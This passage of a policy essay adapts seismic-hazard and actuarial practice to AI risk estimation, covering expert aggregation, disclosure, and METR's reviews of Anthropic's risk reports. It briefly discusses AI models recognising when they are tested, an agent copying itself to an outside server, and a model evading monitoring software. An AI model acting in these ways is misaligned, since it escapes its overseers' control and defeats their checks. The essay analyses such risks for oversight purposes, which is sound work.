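In 1993 the Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. The committee chose to review the wider record of such studies rather than investigate which of the two was right, and concluded that estimates differed mainly because of procedure, not geology. In some earlier projects, no single person or group had been responsible for the combined result. Experts had spent too little time challenging one another face to face, and some had argued for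 their own models instead of weighing everyone's. This diagnosis was an informed judgement rather than a measurement, since the committee never examined the two studies in detail. Budnitz and his co-authors also acknowledge that the two studies used different inputs.

### The SSHAC procedure

US rules require an analysis of the uncertainty in the earthquake that a reactor must withstand. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the procedure of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The current version is *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). The procedure aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

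A study has two main phases. In the first, a team evaluates all the data, models and methods that might be relevant, including ones its members dislike. In the second, the team builds its own model, weighting each alternative by how credible it is. The experts don't have to agree on which theory is correct. At one of the committee's workshops, they disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could have only one. Budnitz and colleagues report that when the experts had to divide weights among all the models, their answers were remarkably similar, so some of the apparent disagreement had come from making them choose only one.

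The team must leave out any model it considers indefensible, because even a token weight can distort the result. If a discredited model predicts a hazard 100 times higher than the rest, a weight of 1% nearly doubles the mean (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also warns of the opposite mistake of making ranges too narrow, which tends to happen because people underestimate what they don't know and because experts may consider only published models.

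No calculation can prove that a team has captured the full range. Confidence has to come from how the team worked, so the procedure gives each participant a defined role:

- **Resource experts** explain a set of data, including its flaws, without arguing for any conclusion.
- **Proponent experts** argue for a particular model and defend it against questions.
- **The technical integration team** questions both groups, builds the final model and takes responsibility for it.
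- **The peer review panel** follows the project from start to finish. Its members don't have to agree with the model, but they must be satisfied that the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices.

One person can fill two roles, as long as everyone knows which role that person is in at the time. Some scientists who took a turn as proponents later revealed weaknesses in their own models or proposed dropping them.

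The Commission also tries to stop the team from working towards a convenient answer. A power company may have chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain level of shaking. If the team learns midway that its estimate is slightly above that level, its members may doubt their higher figures. Analysts therefore present early results as ratios to a base case, so that the team can see which assumptions matter without seeing the estimated hazard. A team estimating AI risk could do the same when a developer has published a threshold for releasing its model.

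The procedure has four levels, which differ in how many people take part and how much they interact:

| Level | Who builds the model | How they learn about other views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Existing data and published work |
| 2 | A small team | The same, plus direct contact with outside experts |
| 3 | Larger teams, usually one for earthquake sources and one for ground motion | Formal workshops on the data, the competing models and the team's draft |
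| 4 | A panel of separate experts or expert teams, led by a facilitator | The same kind of workshops, plus private meetings with the facilitator |

Every level requires independent peer review and enough documentation for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. Cost and effort increase most from Level 2 to Level 3. The Commission regards Levels 3 and 4 as equally reliable.

### How a logic tree works

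The team records its alternatives in a logic tree. Each fork is an uncertain assumption, each branch is a defensible answer, and the weights at a fork add up to 100%. Each full path through the tree is a complete set of assumptions that produces its own hazard estimate.

In a small tree, the first fork might be the largest earthquake a fault can produce, with a weight of 60% on magnitude 6.5 and 40% on magnitude 7.5. The second might be between two ground-motion models, with 70% on model A and 30% on model B.

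| Largest earthquake | Ground-motion model | Weight of path | Damaging events per 100,000 years | Contribution to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | A | 42% | 2 | 0.84 |
| 6.5 | B | 18% | 6 | 1.08 |
| 7.5 | A | 28% | 5 | 1.40 |
| 7.5 | B | 12% | 20 | 2.40 |

The mean is 5.7 events per 100,000 years. The last path has 12% of the weight but contributes 42% of the mean, so a reviewer with limited time should check that path first. A regulator can also see the full range, from 2 to 20, and which assumptions produce each end.

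People who estimate AI risk could build the same kind of tree. The forks might include whether attackers can remove a model's safeguards, how closely test scores predict real success, and whether the steps of an attack are independent. The weights would still be judgements, but readers could replace them with their own and recalculate.

### Whether earthquake estimates became more stable

The committee hoped that a study's results would last five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. It also wanted separate groups that followed the guidance to get comparable results, meaning that their uncertainty bands overlap. That is a lenient test, because wide bands can overlap even when the central estimates differ by a factor of ten.

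There is little direct evidence that the procedure has met either goal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls stability a desirable outcome of the higher levels and expects a thorough search for evidence to produce it, but gives no measurements. A National Academies panel that reviewed the original guidance described the promise of stable results as the committee's own. The panel thought the most important message was that good studies depend on a careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation.

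Most of the evidence on the SSHAC procedure is practitioners' experience. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) collected lessons from early projects, and the Commission consulted 27 practitioners before revising the guidelines in 2018. Regulators and companies have found the procedure useful. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the Commission asked the owners of every operating US nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and they used Level 3 studies. Specialists have also used the procedure in Canada, Japan, South Africa, Spain and Switzerland. The Swiss experience was mixed. Plant operators there completed a Level 4 study in 2004, then began a project in 2008 to refine it and narrow its uncertainty.

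No one appears to have published a direct test of the procedure, which would compare two independent teams' results for the same site. Its best-supported benefit is therefore that outsiders can trace a disagreement to particular branches and weights. Specialists spent years trying to do this for the 1980s studies and never fully succeeded.

AI would be a harder subject than earthquakes. Earthquake specialists have records of many small earthquakes, and the ground changes so slowly that a study remains useful even if it takes years. AI developers may release several models in that time. A Level 3 study would make more sense for questions that outlast a single model, such as how many criminal groups attempt a type of attack or how the attack's steps depend on one another. A smaller team could then add each new model's test results.

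The procedure also needs impartial people who understand the subject, but many specialists in advanced AI work for its developers. The Commission recommends that no single organisation dominate the integration team. Peer reviewers serve as individuals, not as their employers' representatives, and the project records conflicts of interest. Estimators could adopt these rules immediately, although disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it.

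### Six answers from the same two experts

A small example shows how far a standard could narrow the choices. Two experts estimate the chance that an attacker will pass each of three steps. The first gives 0.1 for every step, and the second gives 0.5.

If the estimator multiplies each expert's answers and then averages the two products, the result is

(0.1<sup>3</sup> + 0.5<sup>3</sup>) / 2 = (0.001 + 0.125) / 2 = 6.3%.

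Averaging the answers for each step first gives 0.3, and

0.3<sup>3</sup> = 2.7%.

The estimator could use the geometric mean of odds instead. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 are odds of 1/9 and 1, whose geometric mean is 1/3, or a probability of 0.25. Multiplying that across the three steps gives 0.25<sup>3</sup>, or 1.6%. If the estimator multiplies before averaging, the products 0.001 and 0.125 are odds of 0.0010 and 0.143, whose geometric mean is 0.012, or a probability of 1.2%.

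All four calculations multiply the probabilities of the three steps, but one cause might determine the outcome of all three. For example, the attacker might pass every step if an AI model can evade the victim's monitoring software, and fail every step if it can't. The chance of passing all three then equals the chance of passing one, which is 30% with the arithmetic mean and 25% with the geometric mean of odds.

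| Averaging rule | Multiply, then average | Average, then multiply | One cause drives all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.3% | 2.7% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 1.6% | 25% |

The highest answer is about 25 times the lowest. A standard could rule out most of these figures without deciding which expert is right.

The wording of the question rules out some assumptions. If the experts estimated each step assuming the attacker had passed the earlier ones, the last column is wrong. With a single cause, an attacker who passed the first step would be certain to pass the others, so both experts would have answered 100% for the second and third. If the experts judged each step in isolation, the other two columns assume without justification that the steps are independent. In that case the answers are consistent with any average from 0 to 30%, and a standard could require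 the estimator to report that whole interval or ask the experts the conditional questions.

With conditional questions, 2.7% is also hard to defend. An attacker is five times as likely to pass the first step if the second expert is right, so a success there is evidence for that expert. It raises the second expert's weight from 1/2 to 5/6, and the average for the second step becomes

5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.433.

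After another success, the average for the third step is 0.485. The product, 0.3 × 0.433 × 0.485, is 6.3%, the same as multiplying each expert's probabilities first and then averaging. Averaging each step with fixed weights leaves out the evidence about the experts from earlier steps. A standard could therefore forbid fixed weights unless the estimator has reason to think the experts' errors at different steps are unrelated, perhaps because different specialists judged each step.

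A standard could also rule out using the second row to calculate an expected loss, as with the geometric figure from Bates's survey. For a harm of $1 billion, 1.2% implies an expected loss of $12 million and 6.3% implies $63 million. An estimator summarising opinion could still report the geometric figure beside the arithmetic one.

If the experts answered conditional questions and deserve equal weight, the expected value is therefore 6.3%. This average hides a large disagreement, because the first expert's answer is 0.1% and the second's is 12.5%. Rules about arithmetic can't resolve this 125-fold difference, so the estimator should report both answers along with the average.

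### Four ways to set bounds

The SSHAC procedure produces a defensible range and requires the team to spread weights across it. Without that requirement, an estimator can choose whichever end is more convenient, as pension actuaries could when their standard allowed a range of discount rates. A range is most useful when the evidence rules out some values but can't identify the best of those that remain.

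A compulsory reference case gives estimators less freedom. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on whether treatments are worth their cost. Drug companies submit much of the evidence and benefit from favourable assumptions, so NICE's reference case specifies which costs to count, how to measure health and how to discount future benefits. NICE has long used a discount rate of 3.5% a year.

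The discount rate alone can change a decision. For example, a treatment might cost £600,000 and give a patient one extra year of full health in each of the next 40 years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, those years are worth 21.4 healthy years today, so each costs about £28,100. At 1.5%, they are worth 29.9 years and each costs about £20,100. A company can submit an analysis with different assumptions if it explains them, but it must also submit the reference case. This lets NICE compare two drugs without first checking whether one looks cheaper only because its maker chose a lower rate.

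A reference case for AI-assisted cyberattacks could fix the type of attacker, the state of the safeguards, the time period, the pooling rule and a few possible links between steps. Developers would run it alongside their preferred analysis. The results would be comparable even if the fixed values were wrong, but readers might mistake an agreed value for a well-supported one. Developers might also design their safeguards to do well in the reference case and neglect other attacks.

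Regulators could instead ask for several models with different structures, which Jackson and colleagues think may be the most defensible approach to AI risk. If models built on different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in the result should rise, and any disagreement shows the estimator which structural choices matter. The models can be useful even if they disagree on the size of the risk. One might estimate yearly losses at $50 million and another at $500 million, but if both show that safeguard A prevents more damage than B, and B more than C, a company could use that ranking to choose its next safeguard.

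Combining the models into one number is harder. Weather forecasters use Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. They can check their forecasts every day, but people estimating the risk of rare disasters get almost no feedback. Suppose one model gives a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, another gives 0.01%, and both start with equal weight. Five years without a catastrophe would shift the weights only to about 49% and 51%, so the average would still depend almost entirely on the estimator's starting weights.

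The fourth approach, multiverse analysis, runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. The psychologist Sara Steegen and her colleagues introduced the name in a 2016 paper on how data preparation choices can change a study's conclusions. The 486 versions of the football analysis described earlier are an example, and the table of six answers above is a tiny one. This method makes it hard to hide an inconvenient result. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049 combinations, which a computer can easily run, but someone still has to decide which options are reasonable and remove combinations whose options contradict each other.

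Readers can also mistake the share of results in a multiverse for a probability. Four of the six answers in the table are below 7%, but that doesn't mean there is a two-thirds chance that the risk is below 7%. If the analyst dropped the common-cause column, every answer would be below 7%, although nothing about the attack would have changed. The share of results below a threshold depends on how many options the analyst listed. A logic tree avoids this problem only by attaching weights that someone must defend.

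| Approach | What estimators must do | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible range | Justify each assumption within agreed limits | Clearly unreasonable assumptions | Choosing the convenient end |
| Reference case | Run one fixed set of assumptions | Comparisons between estimates built on different assumptions | Fixed values that are wrong or out of date |
| Several models | Run models with different structures | Reliance on one structure | Data and blind spots that the models share |
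| Multiverse analysis | Run every reasonable combination | Selective reporting | A spread too wide to guide a decision |

These approaches work best together. A standard for AI could require a reference case for comparison and the estimator's own best estimate with a justified range. It could add a multiverse analysis limited to the choices that change the result most. A second model with a different structure would be worth building for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a powerful model for anyone to download.

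### Belief and plausibility

All four approaches can still produce a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is poorly suited to catastrophic AI risks because it mixes chance with ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting belief and plausibility instead. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

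Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the belief that a roll will produce a star is 1/6. Four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much the person doesn't know.

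Lohn would have experts on AI risk divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. If an expert's probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it, two very different experts can both arrive at 25%. One might assign 25% for, 75% against and nothing to ignorance, while the other assigns 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance. Plausibility, which is the evidence for a catastrophe plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A policymaker might respond to the first expert by preparing for a known risk and to the second by paying for research.

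This could also help locate disagreements. Lohn discusses a study in which people concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could assign the same 0.05% to evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptics would assign 49.95% to evidence against it and the concerned group only 0.15%, with the rest going to ignorance. They would then disagree about how good the reasons for reassurance are. The study didn't include the questions needed to check this.

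Belief and plausibility need their own rules for combining experts, and the result depends both on the rule and on whether the experts' remaining weight represents ignorance or counts against the event. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If the remaining 85% and 80% instead count against a catastrophe, the analyst must choose how to treat the conflict between the experts. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives 4.2% for both.

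Dempster's rule can give very poor results, as a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give paradoxical results and that no combining rule is always best. He also notes that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities, so their estimates of belief and plausibility may be less accurate.

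Wide bounds are also hard to use in decisions. A regulator comparing the cost of a safeguard with the loss it might prevent eventually needs a probability or a rule for acting without one. An expert who reports a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% has described the evidence honestly, but the regulator could use those figures to justify almost any decision. Converting them into a probability brings back the assumption they were meant to expose. Lohn's formula gives 25%, while another common rule, which splits the ignorance evenly, gives about 50%.

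Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. A standard could adopt these questions without adopting a rule for combining experts' answers. Estimators would report each expert's answers separately, and readers would see whether a figure of 25% was based on a lot of evidence or almost none.

### When agreed bounds exclude the truth

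The main objection to any agreed bounds is that the truth may lie outside them. Before 2011, Japanese nuclear operators estimated tsunami heights using a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. In 2002 this method gave a maximum of 5.7 metres for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A government earthquake panel meanwhile suggested that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench offshore. The plant's operator, TEPCO, tried that assumption in 2008 and got a height of up to 15.7 metres. It asked the society to study the matter further and didn't build higher defences in the meantime. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant.

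AI forecasters have sometimes shared an error too. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but their median for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. A narrow defensible range built around that forecast would have excluded the actual result.

Shared methods also make companies more likely to be wrong at the same time. If ten companies use separate risk models, each with an independent 10% chance of being badly wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one company is wrong but only one chance in 10 billion that all of them are. If they share one such model, the chance that any company is wrong falls to 10%, but the chance that all ten are wrong rises to 10%. The shared model may be preferable for ordinary losses, but for a catastrophe that could spread across the economy, ten simultaneous failures could be much worse than one.

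Leaving companies free to choose their own assumptions doesn't make their errors independent. They may use the same benchmarks and hire the same few experts, and they all have a commercial reason to prefer low estimates. Agreed bounds can at least rule out the assumptions that suit companies best. A stronger objection to bounds is that they give a shared mistake official approval, which makes it harder for dissenters to be heard.

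One remedy is to make dissent part of the procedure. SSHAC teams invite proponents of controversial models to defend them and must explain in writing why they exclude any existing model. A standard for AI could go further and require estimators to publish the result under the most credible assumption they rejected. At Fukushima, this would have meant publishing the tsunami height estimate of 15.7 metres alongside the 5.7 metre one. Nobody would have been forced to build a higher wall, but regulators and the public would have known that the answer depended on one disputed assumption. The rule can't help with possibilities that nobody has proposed.

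Estimators can also reserve some probability for the chance that everyone is wrong. If an agreed model gives a risk of 0.3%, and the estimator allows a 5% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the true risk is 20%, the total is

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.3%.

More than three-quarters of the total comes from the allowance, and both numbers in it are guesses. Adding it to the main estimate would obscure the part based on evidence, so it is better to report the two separately. The allowance differs from a token weight on a discredited model because it covers explanations nobody has yet examined.

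A safety buffer is easier to enforce. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends one for deciding which category of risk an AI system belongs in. The buffer would depend on the likely measurement error and be larger for more dangerous categories. If a category starts at a 1% risk and estimates are often too low by a factor of three, any system with an estimate above about 0.33% would go into it. But the experts who estimate the risk usually estimate the error too, so if they have all missed the same thing, their buffer will probably be too small.

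When numerical estimates of a risk have unacceptably wide error margins, Caputo and colleagues would define the categories by scenarios instead. The highest category would be the full harm, and the lower ones would be partial versions of it. For loss of control, a lower category might include an AI agent that copies itself to an outside server but shuts down when its developer tells it to. Officials could respond to that event without agreeing on the probability of the worst outcome. However, they would get no warning of a disaster that skipped the lower categories or took a form the scenarios didn't cover.

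## Disclosing assumptions and revising them

TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate could have helped regulators only if they had known which assumption produced it and why the company set it aside. People who estimate AI risk have fewer settled methods than actuaries, so their readers need a fuller account of the assumptions than Standard No. 41 requires. Someone also has to update that account as AI systems change.

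### What a reader needs to rebuild an estimate

To check an estimate of AI risk, or to rebuild it independently, a reader needs:

- the purpose of the estimate, including the decision it is for and the exact harm, period, AI system and safeguards
- the data, with their dates and sources and any records the estimator left out
- the structure of the risk model, as a diagram or computer code that shows how the parts combine
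- each important assumption and the evidence for it
- the alternatives the estimator rejected, with reasons
- the results of the sensitivity analysis, with assumptions changed both one at a time and together
- conflicts of interest, including who paid for the work, who supplied the data and who could block publication
- limits on use, meaning decisions for which the estimate is unsuitable.

An outside analyst can test a disclosure of assumptions by trying to reproduce the estimate from it. If the published expected loss is $60 million and the analyst gets $90 million, something is missing or wrong. If the analyst also gets $60 million, the disclosure is complete, but the estimate could still be wrong because the analyst would have reproduced any mistakes.

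A large risk model may contain hundreds of assumptions, and a reader could easily miss the few that matter. One solution is to fully document any assumption that could change the result by a fifth or more, or move it across a threshold that someone will act on, and to list the others briefly.

### An assumption register

Estimators can keep these entries in an assumption register. Each entry gives the evidence for an assumption, the estimator's confidence in it, the person responsible for it and the event that would reopen it. This one is for an invented parameter in a model of AI-assisted ransomware:

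| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Chance that a criminal group with an AI agent gains administrator rights within a week, once it has broken into the network of a US company with 100 to 500 employees |
| Value | 40%, with a range of 25% to 60% |
| Evidence | The agent succeeded in 24 of 50 tests on simulated networks (48%). The estimator reduced this figure because nobody was defending the networks. |
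| Alternatives rejected | 48%, which assumes no defenders; 15%, the rate in incident records from before such agents existed |
| Effect on the result | Expected yearly loss of $60 million at 40%, $37.5 million at 25% and $90 million at 60% |
| Confidence | Low, because the reduction for defenders is a judgement |
| Conflict of interest | The agent's developer ran the tests |
| Owner | Lead modeller for cyberattacks |
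| Reopen if | A new agent succeeds in at least 34 of 50 similar tests, or someone measures the success rate against live defenders |
| Access | Public, except for the hacking methods that worked, which only approved reviewers can read |

The owner should be a named person. Otherwise the reopening event may happen while everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it.

The estimator chose 34 successes to avoid reacting to luck. If the new agent were no better than the old one, it would still reach 34 about two or three times in 100. But this threshold will miss many real improvements. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would reach 34 out of 50 only about one time in six. The estimator could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or run more tests. With 500 tests of each agent, a threshold with a similar false alarm rate would catch that improvement nearly every time.

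### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida has required detailed disclosure from hurricane modellers since the 1990s. After Hurricane Andrew, insurers wanted to base home insurance rates on private firms' models, which were largely secret. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models were reliable enough for setting rates. Its 12 members include actuaries, a statistician, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and the state's insurance consumer advocate.

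The commission has general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computer standards. "Vulnerability" means how much damage a given wind does to a building. The commission normally revises the standards every two years, and firms must resubmit their models to keep them accepted.

Every firm fills in the same forms. The entries include how often hurricanes strike each part of the coast in the model and in the historical record, the damage the model calculates for a fixed list of past storms, and the expected yearly loss for standard types of house in each ZIP code. Specialists in each field sign a statement that the model meets the standards in their area. For sensitivity tests, the commission has specified hypothetical hurricanes of categories 1, 3 and 5. The modeller runs them many times with different values for inputs such as the storm's central pressure, size and forward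 speed, then reports which inputs affect the losses most.

A firm could still write a persuasive submission about a weak model, so the commission sends a "professional team" to the firm's offices. The team includes an actuary, a statistician, a meteorologist, a structural engineer and a computer scientist. They spend several days questioning staff and examining code and data that the firm won't publish. The team then tells the commission whether it could verify compliance with each standard. The commissioners vote after that, and the model has to meet all of the standards.

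State law exempts the firms' trade secrets from Florida's public records rules, and the commission can close part of a meeting to discuss them. The rest of the submission is public. A homeowner can use it to see how several models treat the same wooden house in the same ZIP code, but not to rebuild a private firm's model. Florida also paid for a group led by Florida International University to build a public model, which outsiders can compare with the private ones.

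The commission controls only the uses the law covers. In 2006 the modelling firm RMS introduced a five-year view of hurricane risk that assumed more frequent storms than the long-run average. This view raised expected losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by about 40%. Florida insurers couldn't use it to set home insurance rates, because the commission hadn't accepted it. But reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, could use it to price the cover they sold in Florida, so the assumption could still raise homeowners' premiums.

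AI regulators could copy the common forms, the fixed test cases and the site visits. The main thing they couldn't copy is the comparison with past claims, which the commission uses to check whether a model reproduces losses that insurers paid. A visiting team could confirm that an AI developer had described its risk model honestly and built it competently, but not that the model's estimates were close to the truth.

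### What twelve developers have committed to

AI developers don't fill in a common disclosure form. Most of what they have promised to disclose is in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

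They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best commitments of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but this would help much less with risk analysis, the area closest to risk estimates. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that some methods of analysing AI risk still have to be developed.

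Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't show that a company broke such a promise. Some companies weakened their commitments without publishing a log of changes and reasons, so readers couldn't easily tell whether new evidence justified the revisions.

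These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scoring also involved judgement, and its criteria follow an approach to risk management developed by a group that included one of the study's authors. A company with a sound but different approach might therefore score badly. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can challenge any of them.

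Some of the frameworks have changed since then. Anthropic replaced its policy in early 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on further changes since the previous report, including changes to two risk thresholds. This section is at least part of the change log that Stelling and her colleagues wanted.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Risk reports are closer to estimates than frameworks are, because the company has to state in them how high it thinks the risk is. Part of Anthropic's 186-page August report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

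Anthropic bases that rating on eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is small, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. Many estimators leave that assumption unstated, but stating it is useful because reviewers can then challenge it.

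A reader also needs to know how the arguments for a claim combine. Anthropic gives four arguments against undetected misalignment, and says that each alone makes it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" and that together they make it "very unlikely". Suppose the chance was initially 20% and each argument cuts the odds to a third. If the arguments are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. If all four depend on the model not recognising when it is being tested, they may count for little more than one argument, and the chance would still be about 8%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

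Anthropic asked METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, to review this part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

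METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because it affects when the estimate needs review. If the model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the estimate needs review as soon as a more capable model exists. A more capable successor may still be safe if the current model's safety comes from working safeguards and the successor has the same ones. A reader who saw only the word "low" in both documents would miss this difference.

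The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of that version therefore had too favourable a picture of the monitoring, and they wouldn't have known it without METR's review, in which METR could warn them without revealing the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions. METR stated these terms at the top of the review, and a standard could easily require this disclosure.

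METR's earlier reviews show a similar gap between conclusions and evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had cited a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded METR. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, METR's confidence came partly from the weeks in which people had used the model without a major incident. That evidence is relevant to whether the model should stay on the market, but it couldn't have justified the release because it didn't exist yet.

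A standard could therefore ask reviewers to judge both whether the estimate is right and whether the developer's own evidence supports it. Reviewers who judge only whether it is right may credit the developer for an estimate that was right by luck.

### Tiered disclosure

Some details in a risk estimate would help attackers. The result in the register entry above, that an AI agent took over 24 of 50 simulated networks, can be public, but a list of the methods that worked would guide criminals. Under tiered disclosure, the public gets the estimate and most of its assumptions, while trusted reviewers also get the dangerous details. Jackson and colleagues consider tiered disclosure necessary for progress in AI risk modelling.

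In October 2026 Anthropic announced different levels of access for reviewers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three. At the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Reviewers at the middle level get more information and don't need permission. Only METR has the top level, where six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers about a removal and say whether it thinks it was justified.

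Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information from the public. Some of it could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. A standard should treat these reasons separately because publishing a method of attack could harm anyone, while publishing a trade secret mainly harms the company. The company also benefits from withholding a secret that is embarrassing. Florida accepts trade secrecy as a reason to keep information from the public but not from its review team.

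A developer can withhold evidence both to protect its commercial interests and to avoid helping others speed up AI development. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

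Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the study and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at very roughly twice the earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much". Outsiders could neither confirm nor refute the doubling from what remained, so those who did not trust METR had little reason to change their minds.

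Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives three reasons. Competing companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents. Scientists outside the companies have different incentives and may choose a different balance between safety and speed. Publishing the evidence also lets readers judge the investigators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra admits that METR's Hugging Face report fell short of this ideal, since it described the methods but left out METR's code and its instructions to the AI analysts.

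When fewer people can check the evidence, an error can be more likely to go unnoticed, even if each of them is better at finding it. If 100 outside researchers read the evidence and each has a 3% chance of noticing a particular error, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. With six trusted reviewers who each have a 20% chance, that falls to 74%. Both figures assume that the readers work independently, which is less likely for six colleagues who use the same methods.

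Reviewers may also depend on the company they review. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it free use of their models. Mother Jones adds that companies still decide how much access to grant, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners, the comparison Anthropic had made. A reviewer who expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

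Sharing secrets also gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026 and systematically probed its systems in May, which included a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

A standard can reduce these problems by requiring a short statement about redactions in every public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Readers would find it even more helpful to know whether the missing material made the reviewers more or less worried, which the October review disclosed.

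### Revising an estimate when the evidence changes

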